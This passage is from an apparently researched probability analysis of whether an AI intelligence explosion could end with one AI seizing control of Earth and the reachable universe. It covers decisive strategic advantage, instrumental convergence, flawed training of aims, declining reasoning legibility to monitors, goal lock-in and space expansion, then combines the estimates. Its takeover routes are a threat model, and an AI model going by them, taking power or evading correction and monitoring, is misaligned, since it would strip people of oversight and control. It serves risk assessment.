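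Shared suppliers could also shorten A's lead. If A needs more chips to run at ten times the old pace, and the manufacturer also has orders from B, A might reach only five times the old pace. Its lead without leaks would then be 30 months instead of 60. A could design better chips, but it would have to show the designs to a manufacturer that also works for its rivals.

If A's progress kept accelerating, its lead could be much larger. With the median inputs of Forethought's simulation, AI software doubles about 16 times in the first six months after automation. Without leaks, A's software would be about 65,000 times as good at research as B's when B began.

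Kokotajlo tried to estimate from history how large a technological lead would be decisive. Between the 1850s and the early twentieth century, new kinds of warship repeatedly made whole fleets obsolete. He also thought that the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the world of 1910. If a lead of about 30 years was decisive then, and AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between four months and three years might be decisive. Leaks would not necessarily erase such a lead quickly. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and still took four years longer to build its own bomb.

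Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. When two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration came from a wind pushing both cars, the time gap would shrink to less than three seconds.

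The table shows the same effect. Without leaks, B is always six months behind. If half of A's extra progress leaks and A runs at ten times the old pace, B automates its research about a month after A does. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead through a takeoff ten times as fast as twentieth-century progress would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in that century. He still thinks a company that did 30% of the important research at the start would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano doubts that a company could do this, but agrees that a major country could get far enough ahead to win a war easily.

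A's lead in ability determines how much stronger its AI is than any opponent it might face, and its lead in time determines how long the AI has before an opponent of similar strength appears.

### Why better plans still take time

An AI with a lead of a few months would have to turn its intelligence into power over the physical world before its rivals caught up. If a project took 12 months to plan and 24 months to build, an AI that planned it instantly would still need 24 months to build it. A better plan might shorten the construction too, but concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, and ships take weeks to cross an ocean. An AI that didn't know how a new material behaved would have to wait for test results.

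Physical work is also hard to hide. Hanson noted that if an intelligence explosion took two years and people noticed it after one, they would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years would be difficult but not unheard of. Such secrecy is more plausible for research inside a laboratory than for new mines and power stations.

Yudkowsky expected a powerful AI to avoid most of these delays with molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule and can copy themselves. He guessed that an AI would reach it after improving by two to six orders of magnitude from the point where self-improvement took off. Hanson, who measured ability as the total capacity to get things done, thought a takeover would require growth of more than 20 orders of magnitude. If such nanomachines are possible and an AI could develop them with few experiments,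 Yudkowsky's figure is more relevant. But nobody has built them, and a plan that depends on them working almost the first time is much less likely to succeed than one that uses existing industry.

An AI might not need to build much if it could gain control of what already exists. Kokotajlo points out that small groups have often taken over large ones. He imagines a company, already controlled by its AI, gaining power over the American government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting. This would avoid construction delays, but people take time to trust a new source of advice, and opponents would have their own AI advisers.

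The delays depend on when the intelligence explosion happens. If robots already run most factories and AI systems direct much of the armed forces, a superior AI could use far more industrial and military equipment than it could today.

### Why an AI might seek power

Even an overwhelming advantage leads to a takeover only if the AI uses it. The usual argument that it would is that almost any large goal is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and influence, and most are impossible for the AI to achieve after someone has switched it off. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The argument doesn't assume that the AI wants to dominate people.

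Suppose an AI must choose between two doors. One leads to a single outcome, in which the AI is off, and the other leads to a room where it can choose any of 99 other outcomes. If each of the 100 outcomes is equally likely to be the one that best serves the AI's goal, the second door has a 99% chance of being the better choice.

However, training does not pick goals at random. Most possible arrangements of metal cannot fly, but engineers still build aeroplanes. If developers can reliably train an AI to accept correction, it does not matter that most other goals would lead it to resist. The argument is much stronger if training gives an AI goals that only resemble the intended ones, because even a small difference could make human control an obstacle to those goals.

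An AI that could finish its work with the resources it had would gain little from a takeover and would risk losing everything if it failed. This is a good reason to expect restraint from an AI that people can still defeat. A decisive strategic advantage would remove most of that risk, so an AI's good behaviour before it has one is limited evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

Hanson doubts that greater intelligence makes disloyalty worse. Economists have long studied how employers can get employees and other agents to act in their interests, and he says they have not found smarter agents to be a bigger problem. He expected AI systems to respect property and law, since they would depend on the same laws to protect themselves from one another. Yudkowsky thought AI systems could easily agree on new rules that left people out. Hanson's argument is reasonable while many systems of similar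 strength need a common legal order, but it gives little reason to expect restraint from a system that no longer needs one.

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) mainly questions whether AI would improve so quickly, because ideas get harder to find and research runs into bottlenecks. Those doubts already lower the estimates for acceleration and room to improve, so they should not also lower the estimate that one system would gain control. More relevant to control is Thorstad's point that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance, in chess for example, so an AI with vastly more compute might not be vastly better at strategy. But linear gains can be enough to win, and they have taken chess programs far beyond the best human players. Real conflicts depend more on resources and luck than chess does, so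 Thorstad's point is still a serious one, though not decisive.

### How well training shapes an AI's aims

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that nobody has observed an AI with its own strategic awareness or with harmful aims that developers could not correct. He adds that current models tend to flatter their users, which looks little like seeking power, and that standard techniques have greatly reduced the rate of catastrophic failures, though he gives no figures. Flattery is weak evidence of good aims, because it shows that training can teach a model to seek approval instead of doing what people want.

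Experiments give some support to both optimists and pessimists. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma, so good behaviour can spread to new situations. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so a good score on a familiar test can be misleading.

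Later work at the same company was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An AI that controlled the world's future would be in a situation very unlike its training examples.

Developers are also becoming less able to check a model's aims by reading its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace this check.

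This evidence shows that developers can influence a model's aims but can't yet verify them well. It doesn't show that current models aim to take power. An intelligence explosion would leave little time to improve the methods for influencing and verifying aims. AI systems could do much of that research, which might let safety keep pace with capability, but people would have to judge the research while relying on systems whose aims they couldn't fully check.

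### Takeovers that fall outside this estimate

Some people think AI could take power more easily without an intelligence explosion, because systems that already made most decisions for companies and governments might not need to be far more intelligent than people, or far ahead of one another, to do it. By 2021 Kokotajlo considered something like this the most plausible disaster. He pictured many powerful systems deciding at about the same time to stop obeying people, much like a coup.

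An AI with its own aims might have a reason to avoid improving itself. A more capable successor could have different goals, so the AI would first have to solve the same control problem as its developers. If it could already take power, it might prefer to do that before improving itself.

This estimate excludes takeovers that happen without an intelligence explosion, but most published figures for the risk from AI include them. For example, if the chance of any kind of AI takeover is 20%, and three-quarters of that risk comes from slower routes, the chance of takeover through an explosion is 5%.

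This estimate also excludes cases where people seize power using an obedient AI, though many broader estimates of catastrophic risk include them. Such a case would count here only if the AI later took power from those people. That is a real possibility, because they would have to trust it with the work that soldiers and officials do now.

### A low and a moderate value

Both values assume that AI has automated its own research, accelerated, and far surpassed humans in the skills a takeover needs. The chance of control is the chance that one system gains a decisive strategic advantage, multiplied by the chance that it then uses that advantage to take control from people.

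A sceptic might put these probabilities at 20% and 10%, which multiply to 2%. They might choose 20% because they expect leaks, common suppliers and government intervention to keep several systems close in capability, and physical delays to outlast any lead. They might choose 10% because they think training will usually produce an AI that accepts human direction, and developers will notice most failures before the AI becomes too strong to stop.

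A moderate estimate might be 60% times 40%, or 24%. Someone who holds this estimate expects the intelligence explosion to happen mostly in software, inside one well-guarded project, and to create a gap in ability so large that a few months are enough to gain control. They also think that training shapes behaviour in familiar situations much better than it shapes aims, and that an AI people could no longer correct would act on its actual aims.

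The first number should depend on how the AI got so far ahead. If all the improvement came from software in less than a year, even a sceptic might put it well above 20%. If AI had to build factories and power stations in many countries first, 60% would be hard to defend unless one country or company already controlled most of those facilities.

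## From control of Earth to control of the light cone

The durability condition holds if an AI that has taken control of Earth keeps that control for good and extends it to everything a civilisation from Earth could reach. The expansion would take billions of years, but only the takeover of Earth has to happen within a lifetime.

### How much there is to reach

Space is expanding faster and faster, so distant galaxies are moving out of reach. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that light leaving Earth today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe, and nothing done on Earth from now on can affect the rest. The calculation assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. If the expansion stopped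 accelerating, this limit might not apply.

Light would take about 30 billion years to get to half of the reachable galaxies and 100 billion years to get to 99% of them. Slower travel shrinks the reachable region. A probe that averaged a tenth of the speed of light could get only a tenth as far in every direction, so it could reach only a thousandth of the volume.

An AI that delayed its expansion into space would lose very little of the reachable universe. About three galaxies become unreachable each year, which is one part in 5 billion of the region's volume. By Ord's figures, a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, and 100 million years about 2%. An AI that controlled Earth could therefore spend thousands of years making itself secure before it launched anything.

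### Launching the probes

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what it would take to send probes to every galaxy within range. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid and uses the material there to build copies of itself and more probes. They assumed that a replicator weighs 30 grams, including the AI that runs it. They compared it to an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and uses sunlight to grow into a huge tree.

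The energy would come from a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, built from material mined on Mercury. Construction would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A tenth of the energy would go into launching material into space, where machines would take five years to turn it into collectors. The new collectors would supply energy to launch more material, so the swarm would grow exponentially. On these assumptions, the whole planet would be used up in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

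The table shows how long the swarm would then need to power the launches, if it turned a third of the Sun's output into useful energy and the launchers wasted half of that. The probes need rockets only to slow down when they arrive.

| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within range | Launch time with 30-gram replicators | Launch time with 500-tonne replicators |
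|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 940 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,400 years |

These times allow for two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, 99% of light speed, where a collision with a speck of dust could destroy a probe. Even the fastest probes reach fewer galaxies than Ord's 20 billion, partly because Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright galaxies and partly because a coasting probe loses speed as space expands.

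The 30-gram replicator is the most speculative part of the plan. Nobody has built a machine of any size that can copy itself from raw rock. The last column uses a 1980 design with much more cautious assumptions, and the launches then take centuries or millennia. Even a million years' delay loses almost none of the reachable universe, so the slower launches hardly change the final result.

The AI would also have to stop anyone else from launching first, because it could never catch a probe that had a head start and travelled at the same speed. Sending one of the fission probes in the table would take as much energy as humanity now uses in about two and a half years, so rivals could hardly do it secretly. Lighter probes need far less energy, but they need technology that an AI in control of Earth would probably keep from rivals.

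### Keeping the same goals for billions of years

An AI could reach other galaxies and still lose control of what happens there. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world with a single decision-maker at the top level. According to *What is lock-in?*, the physicist Jess Riedel considers values "locked in" when a singleton holds them and they do not change.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI could make such stability possible for millions or even trillions of years. Human regimes often end because a ruler dies and the successors fight one another or want something different. Software does not age, so an AI would never need a successor. Soldiers and officials can turn against a ruler, but an AI could fill those posts with copies of itself. It could also store its original version in many places, then consult or restore it if later versions drifted.

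Error correction makes the storage part of this argument very strong. Suppose an AI keeps 21 copies of a file, and each bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a year. Once a year the AI compares the copies and resets every bit to the majority value. A bit goes wrong only if it flips in at least 11 copies in the same year, which has a probability of about 3.5 × 10^−28. A file of 10^15 bits, roughly what Armstrong and Sandberg allow for the connections in a human brain, would have about a 0.4% chance of containing an error after 10 billion years.

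This assumes that the errors are independent. Perfect copying would reproduce a design fault in every copy. *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* gives examples of such faults, including goals that contradict each other and goals that stop making sense once the AI learns more about the world. An AI that had already defeated all opposition would probably not have the crudest faults. But it might have some that appear only after a million years, and it could not test for them in advance.

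An AI also has to learn, and a system that learns is no longer an exact copy. It could keep its goals in a protected file and let only its knowledge change, but it would still have to interpret those goals in situations their designers never imagined. Few people have studied this problem in depth. The blog Cold Takes had argued that billion-year stability is possible, but its post *Weak point in “most important century”* calls its own main discussion of the subject "pretty hand-wavy".

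### Copies too far apart to take orders

Sceptics think a singleton would break up even if its files survived, because an AI that spread through space would have to act through distant agents. Agents bound by strict rules would cope badly with surprises, but some might pursue their own aims if given more freedom. Armies face the same choice when they decide how much to leave to officers in the field. Animals have a similar problem with cancer, in which cells multiply at the expense of the body.

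Distance makes it much worse. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates how many messages could ever pass between a new colony and its home galaxy before the expansion of space cuts them off. If the civilisation expands at a fraction v of the speed of light, the share of its final volume in which at least n one-way messages are possible is

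1 / (1 + vn)³

If the AI expanded at close to the speed of light, colonies in only an eighth of the volume it finally reached could ever send a signal home, and colonies in only a twenty-seventh could also receive an answer. If it expanded at half the speed of light, colonies in 30% of the volume could send a signal home. In either case, the original AI would never learn whether most of its colonies had stayed loyal.

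Those colonies might not need orders, however. If each probe carried the same AI with the same goals, it would do what the original would have done in the same situation. Human agents have interests of their own because evolution shaped each person to reproduce, but copies of an AI need not share that history. Cancer exists partly because cells copy themselves imperfectly, whereas engineers can already copy files with almost no errors. An AI could also trade some of its agents' capability for reliability. That would be a serious handicap against a competitor, but a singleton that began with no rivals could tolerate it.

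Continued expansion would not prove that control had lasted. Olson points out that colonisation could continue after goals had drifted, provided the AI in each settled galaxy had its own reason to settle the next. By the standard used here, a colony whose AI had developed different goals and could resist the original would be a rival, so the original would have lost control of that region, but people would not have regained it. Ord estimates that after about 150 billion years, neighbouring groups of galaxies will be too far apart to affect each other, so nobody could then take over a group from outside.

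### What the empty sky shows

If AI takeovers were common in the universe, some of them should have happened long before humans existed. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. Yet astronomers have found no sign of such an expansion.

The "Great Filter" is Hanson's name for whatever prevents nearly all matter from turning into life that spreads visibly through space. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a LessWrong post, argues that unfriendly AI (UFAI), meaning AI whose goals are bad for people, cannot explain why the sky looks empty, because an AI that destroyed its makers and then spread across galaxies would itself be visible. According to Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett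 has suggested that AI might be the filter because it could cut civilisations short. This would require the AI to die out too or stay at home, so someone who accepts Garrett's explanation should think durability less likely.

The main reply is that if an expansion had already reached us, we would not be here to see it. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, model "grabby" civilisations, which spread quickly, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilisations like ours from arising there. The paper starts from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early. If advanced life requires six very unlikely steps, a planet with twice as much time has 2^6, or 64, times the chance of producing it. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, so most advanced life should appear in the distant future. Grabby civilisations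 would solve the puzzle by filling the universe before then, so that civilisations like ours could arise only early, while the sky still looked empty.

They estimate that such civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. We see none because they expand at nearly the speed of light. Suppose a civilisation started a billion light years away, and ignore the expansion of space. If its frontier moves at 99% of light speed, it reaches us only 10 million years after the civilisation's first light does. If it moves at half the speed of light, observers here could see the civilisation for a billion years before it arrived.

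A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that if fast expanders were common, most civilisations with empty skies should have arisen much earlier than ours. Hanson and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that our date is typical of the dates when grabby civilisations begin, and fitting the number of these civilisations to that date. Their model therefore shows that an empty sky is compatible with many expanding civilisations, but it is weak evidence that they exist.

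Expansion might also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without capturing the light of whole galaxies, the kind of activity infrared surveys can detect. Ord adds that a civilisation could delay visible work in each galaxy until the light from it could no longer warn anyone outside.

How much an empty sky should lower the estimate depends on how common civilisations are. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that 1,000 civilisations like ours arose where we could have seen the results and that none did. They also think the chance of such a civilisation producing a visibly expanding AI is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%. An empty sky practically rules out 1,000 civilisations with a 20% chance each. But we would certainly see an empty sky if there were no other civilisations, and would have a 37% chance of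 seeing one if there were 1,000 with a 0.1% chance each. By Bayes' rule, the average chance of an expanding AI falls only from 10% to 8.5%. It would fall even less if some expansions were too fast or too quiet for us to see.

Someone who is sure that civilisations are common should lower their estimate much more. Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if the chance of such a civilisation becoming grabby is below about 1 in 10,000. But that chance covers every kind of lasting expansion, including expansion directed by people. The empty sky is about equally strong evidence against all of them, so it cannot show that a takeover is less likely than a good outcome.

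Aliens could also limit how much an AI from Earth controlled. In the grabby model, each civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, well under 1% of the 20 billion within reach of light from Earth. No AI from Earth could then control its whole light cone. But this estimate concerns whether an AI takes everything that a civilisation from Earth would otherwise have held, so aliens would reduce what is at stake but not the probability.

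### A value for durability

A sceptic might give an AI that controls Earth a 50% chance of avoiding a breakdown or split while it is confined to the solar system, and its distant copies a 50% chance of keeping the same goals afterwards, for a combined 25%. Someone convinced by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman might use 95% and 90%, for a combined chance of about 85%. The durability requirement therefore divides the total probability by between 1.2 and 4. The control condition has a larger effect, dividing it by at least 4 even on the moderate view.

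Most published estimates of AI risk leave out durability because they are about extinction or the loss of human control over Earth, either of which could happen without any AI ever reaching another galaxy. Forecasters also have little reason to put a number on something that nobody could check for millions of years. Readers can compare such an estimate with this one by first multiplying it by their own figure for durability.

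## Combining the conditions into one probability

The chance of the whole event is the product of the chances of the five conditions, as long as each figure assumes that the earlier conditions have held. The table shows this calculation for two imaginary forecasters, one who doubts nearly every condition and one who finds the scenario plausible. The last column gives the range that the evidence on each condition seemed to support.

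| Condition | Low | Moderate | Supported range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 80% | 95% | 70–97% |
| Acceleration | 30% | 60% | 35–85% |
| Room to improve | 30% | 60% | 45–90% |
| Control | 5% | 25% | 2–24% |
| Durability | 50% | 80% | 25–85% |
| Whole event | 0.18% | 6.8% | 0.06–15% |

The two totals are

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0018

0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.0684

The low forecaster gives automation 80%, which leaves room for a lasting ban or for AI that never learns to choose good research questions. They give acceleration 30% because compute for experiments is short, and room to improve 30% because they assume that software probably stalls after a few factors of ten, or that the gains stay mostly in coding and mathematics. Both 30% figures are below the supported range. The forecaster gives control 5%, which is higher than the earlier sceptic's figure and could be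 a 25% chance of a decisive lead times a 20% chance that the AI uses it against people. They give durability 50% because of doubts about distant copies that can never report back.

The moderate forecaster thinks little except a ban or a disaster could stop automation for a lifetime. Their 60% for acceleration matches Forethought's chance that r is above 1. They also assign 60% to the room-to-improve condition, because Forethought's distant ceiling seems plausible to them but depends on a lot of guesswork. Their 25% for control rounds up the earlier moderate estimate of 24%. They base their durability estimate on error correction and the absence of rivals.

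### Which condition matters most

The next table changes one input at a time, giving each forecaster the other's figure for a single condition.

| Condition changed | Low forecaster's new total | Moderate forecaster's new total |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | 0.21% | 5.8% |
| Acceleration | 0.36% | 3.4% |
| Room to improve | 0.36% | 3.4% |
| Control | 0.90% | 1.4% |
| Durability | 0.29% | 4.3% |

The moderate total is 38 times the low one. Control accounts for a factor of 5 in that gap, acceleration and room to improve for 2 each, durability for 1.6, and automation for 1.2.

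Most news about AI concerns automation, which is the condition that matters least here. If the low forecaster became certain that AI will automate AI research, their total would rise only from 0.18% to 0.23%. Evidence about leaks between companies, or about how well training shapes an AI's aims, could change the total much more. If the moderate forecaster kept their other four figures, they would need to put the probability of control below 3.7% to bring their total under 1%.

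### Conditions that rise and fall together

The product can be badly wrong if someone estimates each condition separately. Suppose there are five conditions and each has a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 3%. But suppose the world is equally likely to be one of two kinds. In one kind, where intelligence is easy to improve and easy to turn into power, every condition has a 90% chance. In the other, every condition has a 10% chance. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all five is

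½ × 0.9^5 + ½ × 0.1^5 = 29.5%

The chain rule gives the same answer if each condition's probability is updated on the earlier ones having held. The first condition has a 50% chance. If it holds, the world is probably the favourable kind, so the second has an 82% chance. Each later condition has about a 90% chance if all the earlier ones held.

The five real conditions are probably less closely linked, but the same mistake is easy to make with them. Suppose AI has automated its research and progress has accelerated. There might be a 35% chance that software alone takes AI far beyond people, a 25% chance that it also needs many new chips to get that far, and a 40% chance that it falls short. The chance that one system then takes control might be 38% in the first case, 7% in the second and zero in the third. The average chance of control is 15% over all three cases and 25%, the moderate forecaster's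 figure, over the two in which AI gets far enough. Using 15% in the calculation would count the chance that AI falls short twice, giving a total of 4.1% instead of 6.8%.

Links between conditions can also lower the combined probability. A very rapid acceleration might frighten governments into seizing the data centres, which would make control less likely in the scenarios where AI improved fastest. If two conditions each have a 50% chance overall, but the circumstances that give either one a 90% chance give the other only 10%, the chance of both is 9%, rather than the 25% it would be if they were independent.

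### Too many steps, or a story with too few

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that nobody should estimate probabilities by multiplying a list of stages. His main example is an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at best of passing each stage and put his chance of winning the nomination at 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him about a 75% chance of passing the other two, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's figures.

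Yudkowsky thinks Silver judged the later contests by picturing Trump as he stood in August 2015, rather than as a candidate who had already won the early ones. Even people who know they should update on the earlier stages find it hard to update enough, because an imagined surprise affects them less than a real one. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the party convention, never took place.

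Yudkowsky adds that people prefer middling numbers, so a longer list of conditions produces a smaller product. The moderate total of 6.8% corresponds to an average of about 58% for each of five conditions. Someone who split the same event into 20 steps would need to average 87% per step to get the same total. If they were comfortable with only 80% per step, they would get 1.2% without having learned anything new about AI.

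The method has defenders, however. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters multiplied steps "all the time". Others objected that calling the method a fallacy lets people dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. Yudkowsky had mocked Jeff Kaufman's long list of things that must go right for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) to work. Kaufman replied that he had since removed the steps that were very likely to succeed and cut the allowance for unnamed problems, which is a sensible way to repair the estimate while still multiplying.

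Yudkowsky has also warned against the opposite error of judging a combination of events too likely. In *Burdensome Details*, he describes an experiment in which 68% of subjects thought President Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers and cut aid to local governments than to support unwed mothers. Two events together can never be more likely than one of them, but the extra detail made the story more convincing. Farnam Street, a blog about decision-making, describes a similar result with marbles. People would rather bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that is 90% red than on drawing one from a bag that is 50% red, although the seven draws succeed only 48% of the time.

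Alexander Kruel, who wrote *What To Do* as XiXiDu, argued in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012) that the case for an intelligence explosion is "strongly conjunctive", meaning that many separate things all have to be true. Kruel listed five premises: rapid self-improvement is logically possible, it is physically possible, it is economically feasible, it is the default result of building general AI, and people will develop such AI quickly. The probability of an intelligence explosion is the probability that all five are true, but Kruel gave no numbers.

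Kruel's best example of the gap between knowledge and power is a group of 100 leading scientists and military strategists who travel back to ancient Rome with machine guns. They would soon run out of ammunition, because they would have no industry to make more. A story in which an AI thinks of a brilliant plan and then rules the world leaves out this kind of difficulty. The low forecaster gives it a lot of weight in choosing 5% for control.

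But Kruel's list makes the event look less likely than it should. Anything economically feasible is also physically and logically possible, so the first three premises together are exactly as likely as the third alone. Someone who gave each of them 70% and multiplied would get 34%, when the answer should still be 70%. The fourth premise isn't strictly necessary, because one developer's dangerous system could be enough even if most systems were safe. The fifth premise is about AI that becomes superhuman almost overnight, but AI could take years to become superhuman and still take control within a human lifetime.

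Listing many routes to an event can make it seem more likely than it is, just as listing many steps can make it seem less likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how this happens when people add up moderate probabilities for many possibilities. Suppose an AI could take control in four ways, each with a 20% chance of working. Adding these gives 80%, but the chance that at least one works is 59% if the four are independent, and could be as low as 20% if they all depend on the same weakness in human defences.

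### A ten-step estimate after three and a half years

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates the chance that AI will do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less by 2043. The paper was entered in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges had put the chance of AGI by that year between about 10% and 45%. Sanders worked at OpenAI and had a doctorate in the physics of computer chips, so inexperience doesn't explain the low figure. Readers can compare this method with later events, and the last column of the table is an illustrative update for late 2026.

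| Step, given the ones before it | Estimate in 2023 | Illustrative estimate now |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough algorithms | 60% | 90% |
| Faster learning than people | 40% | 80% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 70% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 60% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 80% |
| No long delay from regulation | 70% | 70% |
| No long delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 90% |
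| No long delay from war | 70% | 70% |
| No long delay from pandemics | 90% | 90% |
| No long delay from a depression | 95% | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 9% |

In judging whether good algorithms would arrive, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders relied partly on the slow progress of self-driving cars, which they called "child's play" compared with AGI. They doubted that AI drivers would match people in cost and quality even by 2043. Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. The cars still struggle with unusual situations, and California barred them from freeways in November after several drove into a construction closure. Overall, though, self-driving cars are now more evidence for good algorithms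 than against them.

The estimate for learning was based on a comparison with human training. An AI chef that improves its recipe after every soufflé can't bake a hundred in sequence any faster than a person can. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if AI had to learn every job this way, there would be no AI chemists or lawyers until about 2073. Developers have avoided the problem in coding and mathematics by letting many copies practise at once on tasks that a computer can check, but they haven't done so for every kind of work. METR expects AI's time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

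The cost estimate lowered the combined probability the most, and it has held up the worst. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's computation at 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, which would cost around $1 million an hour on 2023 chips. They expected chips to become only 10 to 100 times as cost-effective, so AI would also have to do the same work with perhaps a thousandth of the brain's computation.

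AI agents now do long software tasks for far less than $1 million an hour, but cost still matters. Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the well-known graphs of growing time horizons leave it out. *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, in The Decoder, describes a METR test in which six models tried to speed up AI training that people had already heavily optimised. Each further 1% improvement took people about $2,500 worth of work. The agents stopped being cheaper than people after spending between $0 and $3,300. AI can therefore be cheap for ordinary work and still cost more than people at the edge of research.

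The supply of AI chips has also grown much faster than the 2023 figures suggested. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from annual data-centre sales of about $16 billion at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, November 2026) implies an annual rate of about $430 billion, or 27 times as much, though part of the rise came from higher prices. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the world would need between 70,000 and 200 million silicon wafers of AI chips a year. The low estimate is only three and a half times what Nvidia used in 2023, but the high one remains far out of reach.

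Robots are harder to judge, because most of the recent progress has been in software. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that the world would have to make about 40 million robots a year for AI to do a tenth of human work, and factories now make far fewer. No one can score the five possible delays until 2043, but the 2026 campaign to slow AI down makes Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 30% estimate for a long delay from regulation look reasonable.

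Changing four of the ten probabilities raises their product more than twentyfold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warned that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they made each one conditional. For example, they assigned higher probabilities to war and regulation in worlds where AI was close. The product is still no more reliable than its weakest input, a guess about how much computation intelligence requires.

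A critic on the forum page for *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* objected to the structure as well as the numbers. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and better AI can work with clumsier robots, so success at one step can make up for failure at another. If five quantities vary independently and symmetrically around their averages, their sum has a 50% chance of being above average, but the chance that all five are above average is 3%. Sanders replied that the estimates for wars and pandemics covered only events severe enough to delay AGI beyond 2043. He thought the main disagreement was about how quickly AI would improve itself.

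The same objection is weaker against the five conditions here. The estimates for acceleration and room to improve already account for the possibility that chips make up for slow software. Nothing can make up for an AI's failure to take power from people, however intelligent it is, because taking over the reachable universe requires taking that power.

The 0.4% figure was also for a much more demanding kind of automation than an intelligence explosion needs, so even if it were correct, the probability of meeting the automation condition could be higher.

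### Nielsen's range

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, tried to work out which probabilities a reasonable person could hold. Nielsen used three steps: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years (A), these quickly make themselves far more intelligent (B), and the world changes beyond recognition (C). Then

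P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B)

Nielsen allowed 10% to 90% for each of the first two steps and 20% to 90% for the last, which gives a total between 0.2% and 73%. Nielsen considered both ends extreme and suggested that a moderate person might use narrower ranges, 20% to 80% for each of the first two steps and 30% to 80% for the last. Those give roughly 1% to 50%.

This is not the probability of a takeover, because a transformed world could still be under human control. But A and B together correspond roughly to automation, acceleration and room to improve. Nielsen's moderate ranges put their combined probability at 4% to 64%, and the two forecasters' figures, 7% and 34%, are both within that range. Combining the ends of Nielsen's range with the low and moderate figures for control and durability gives 0.1% to 13% for the whole event.

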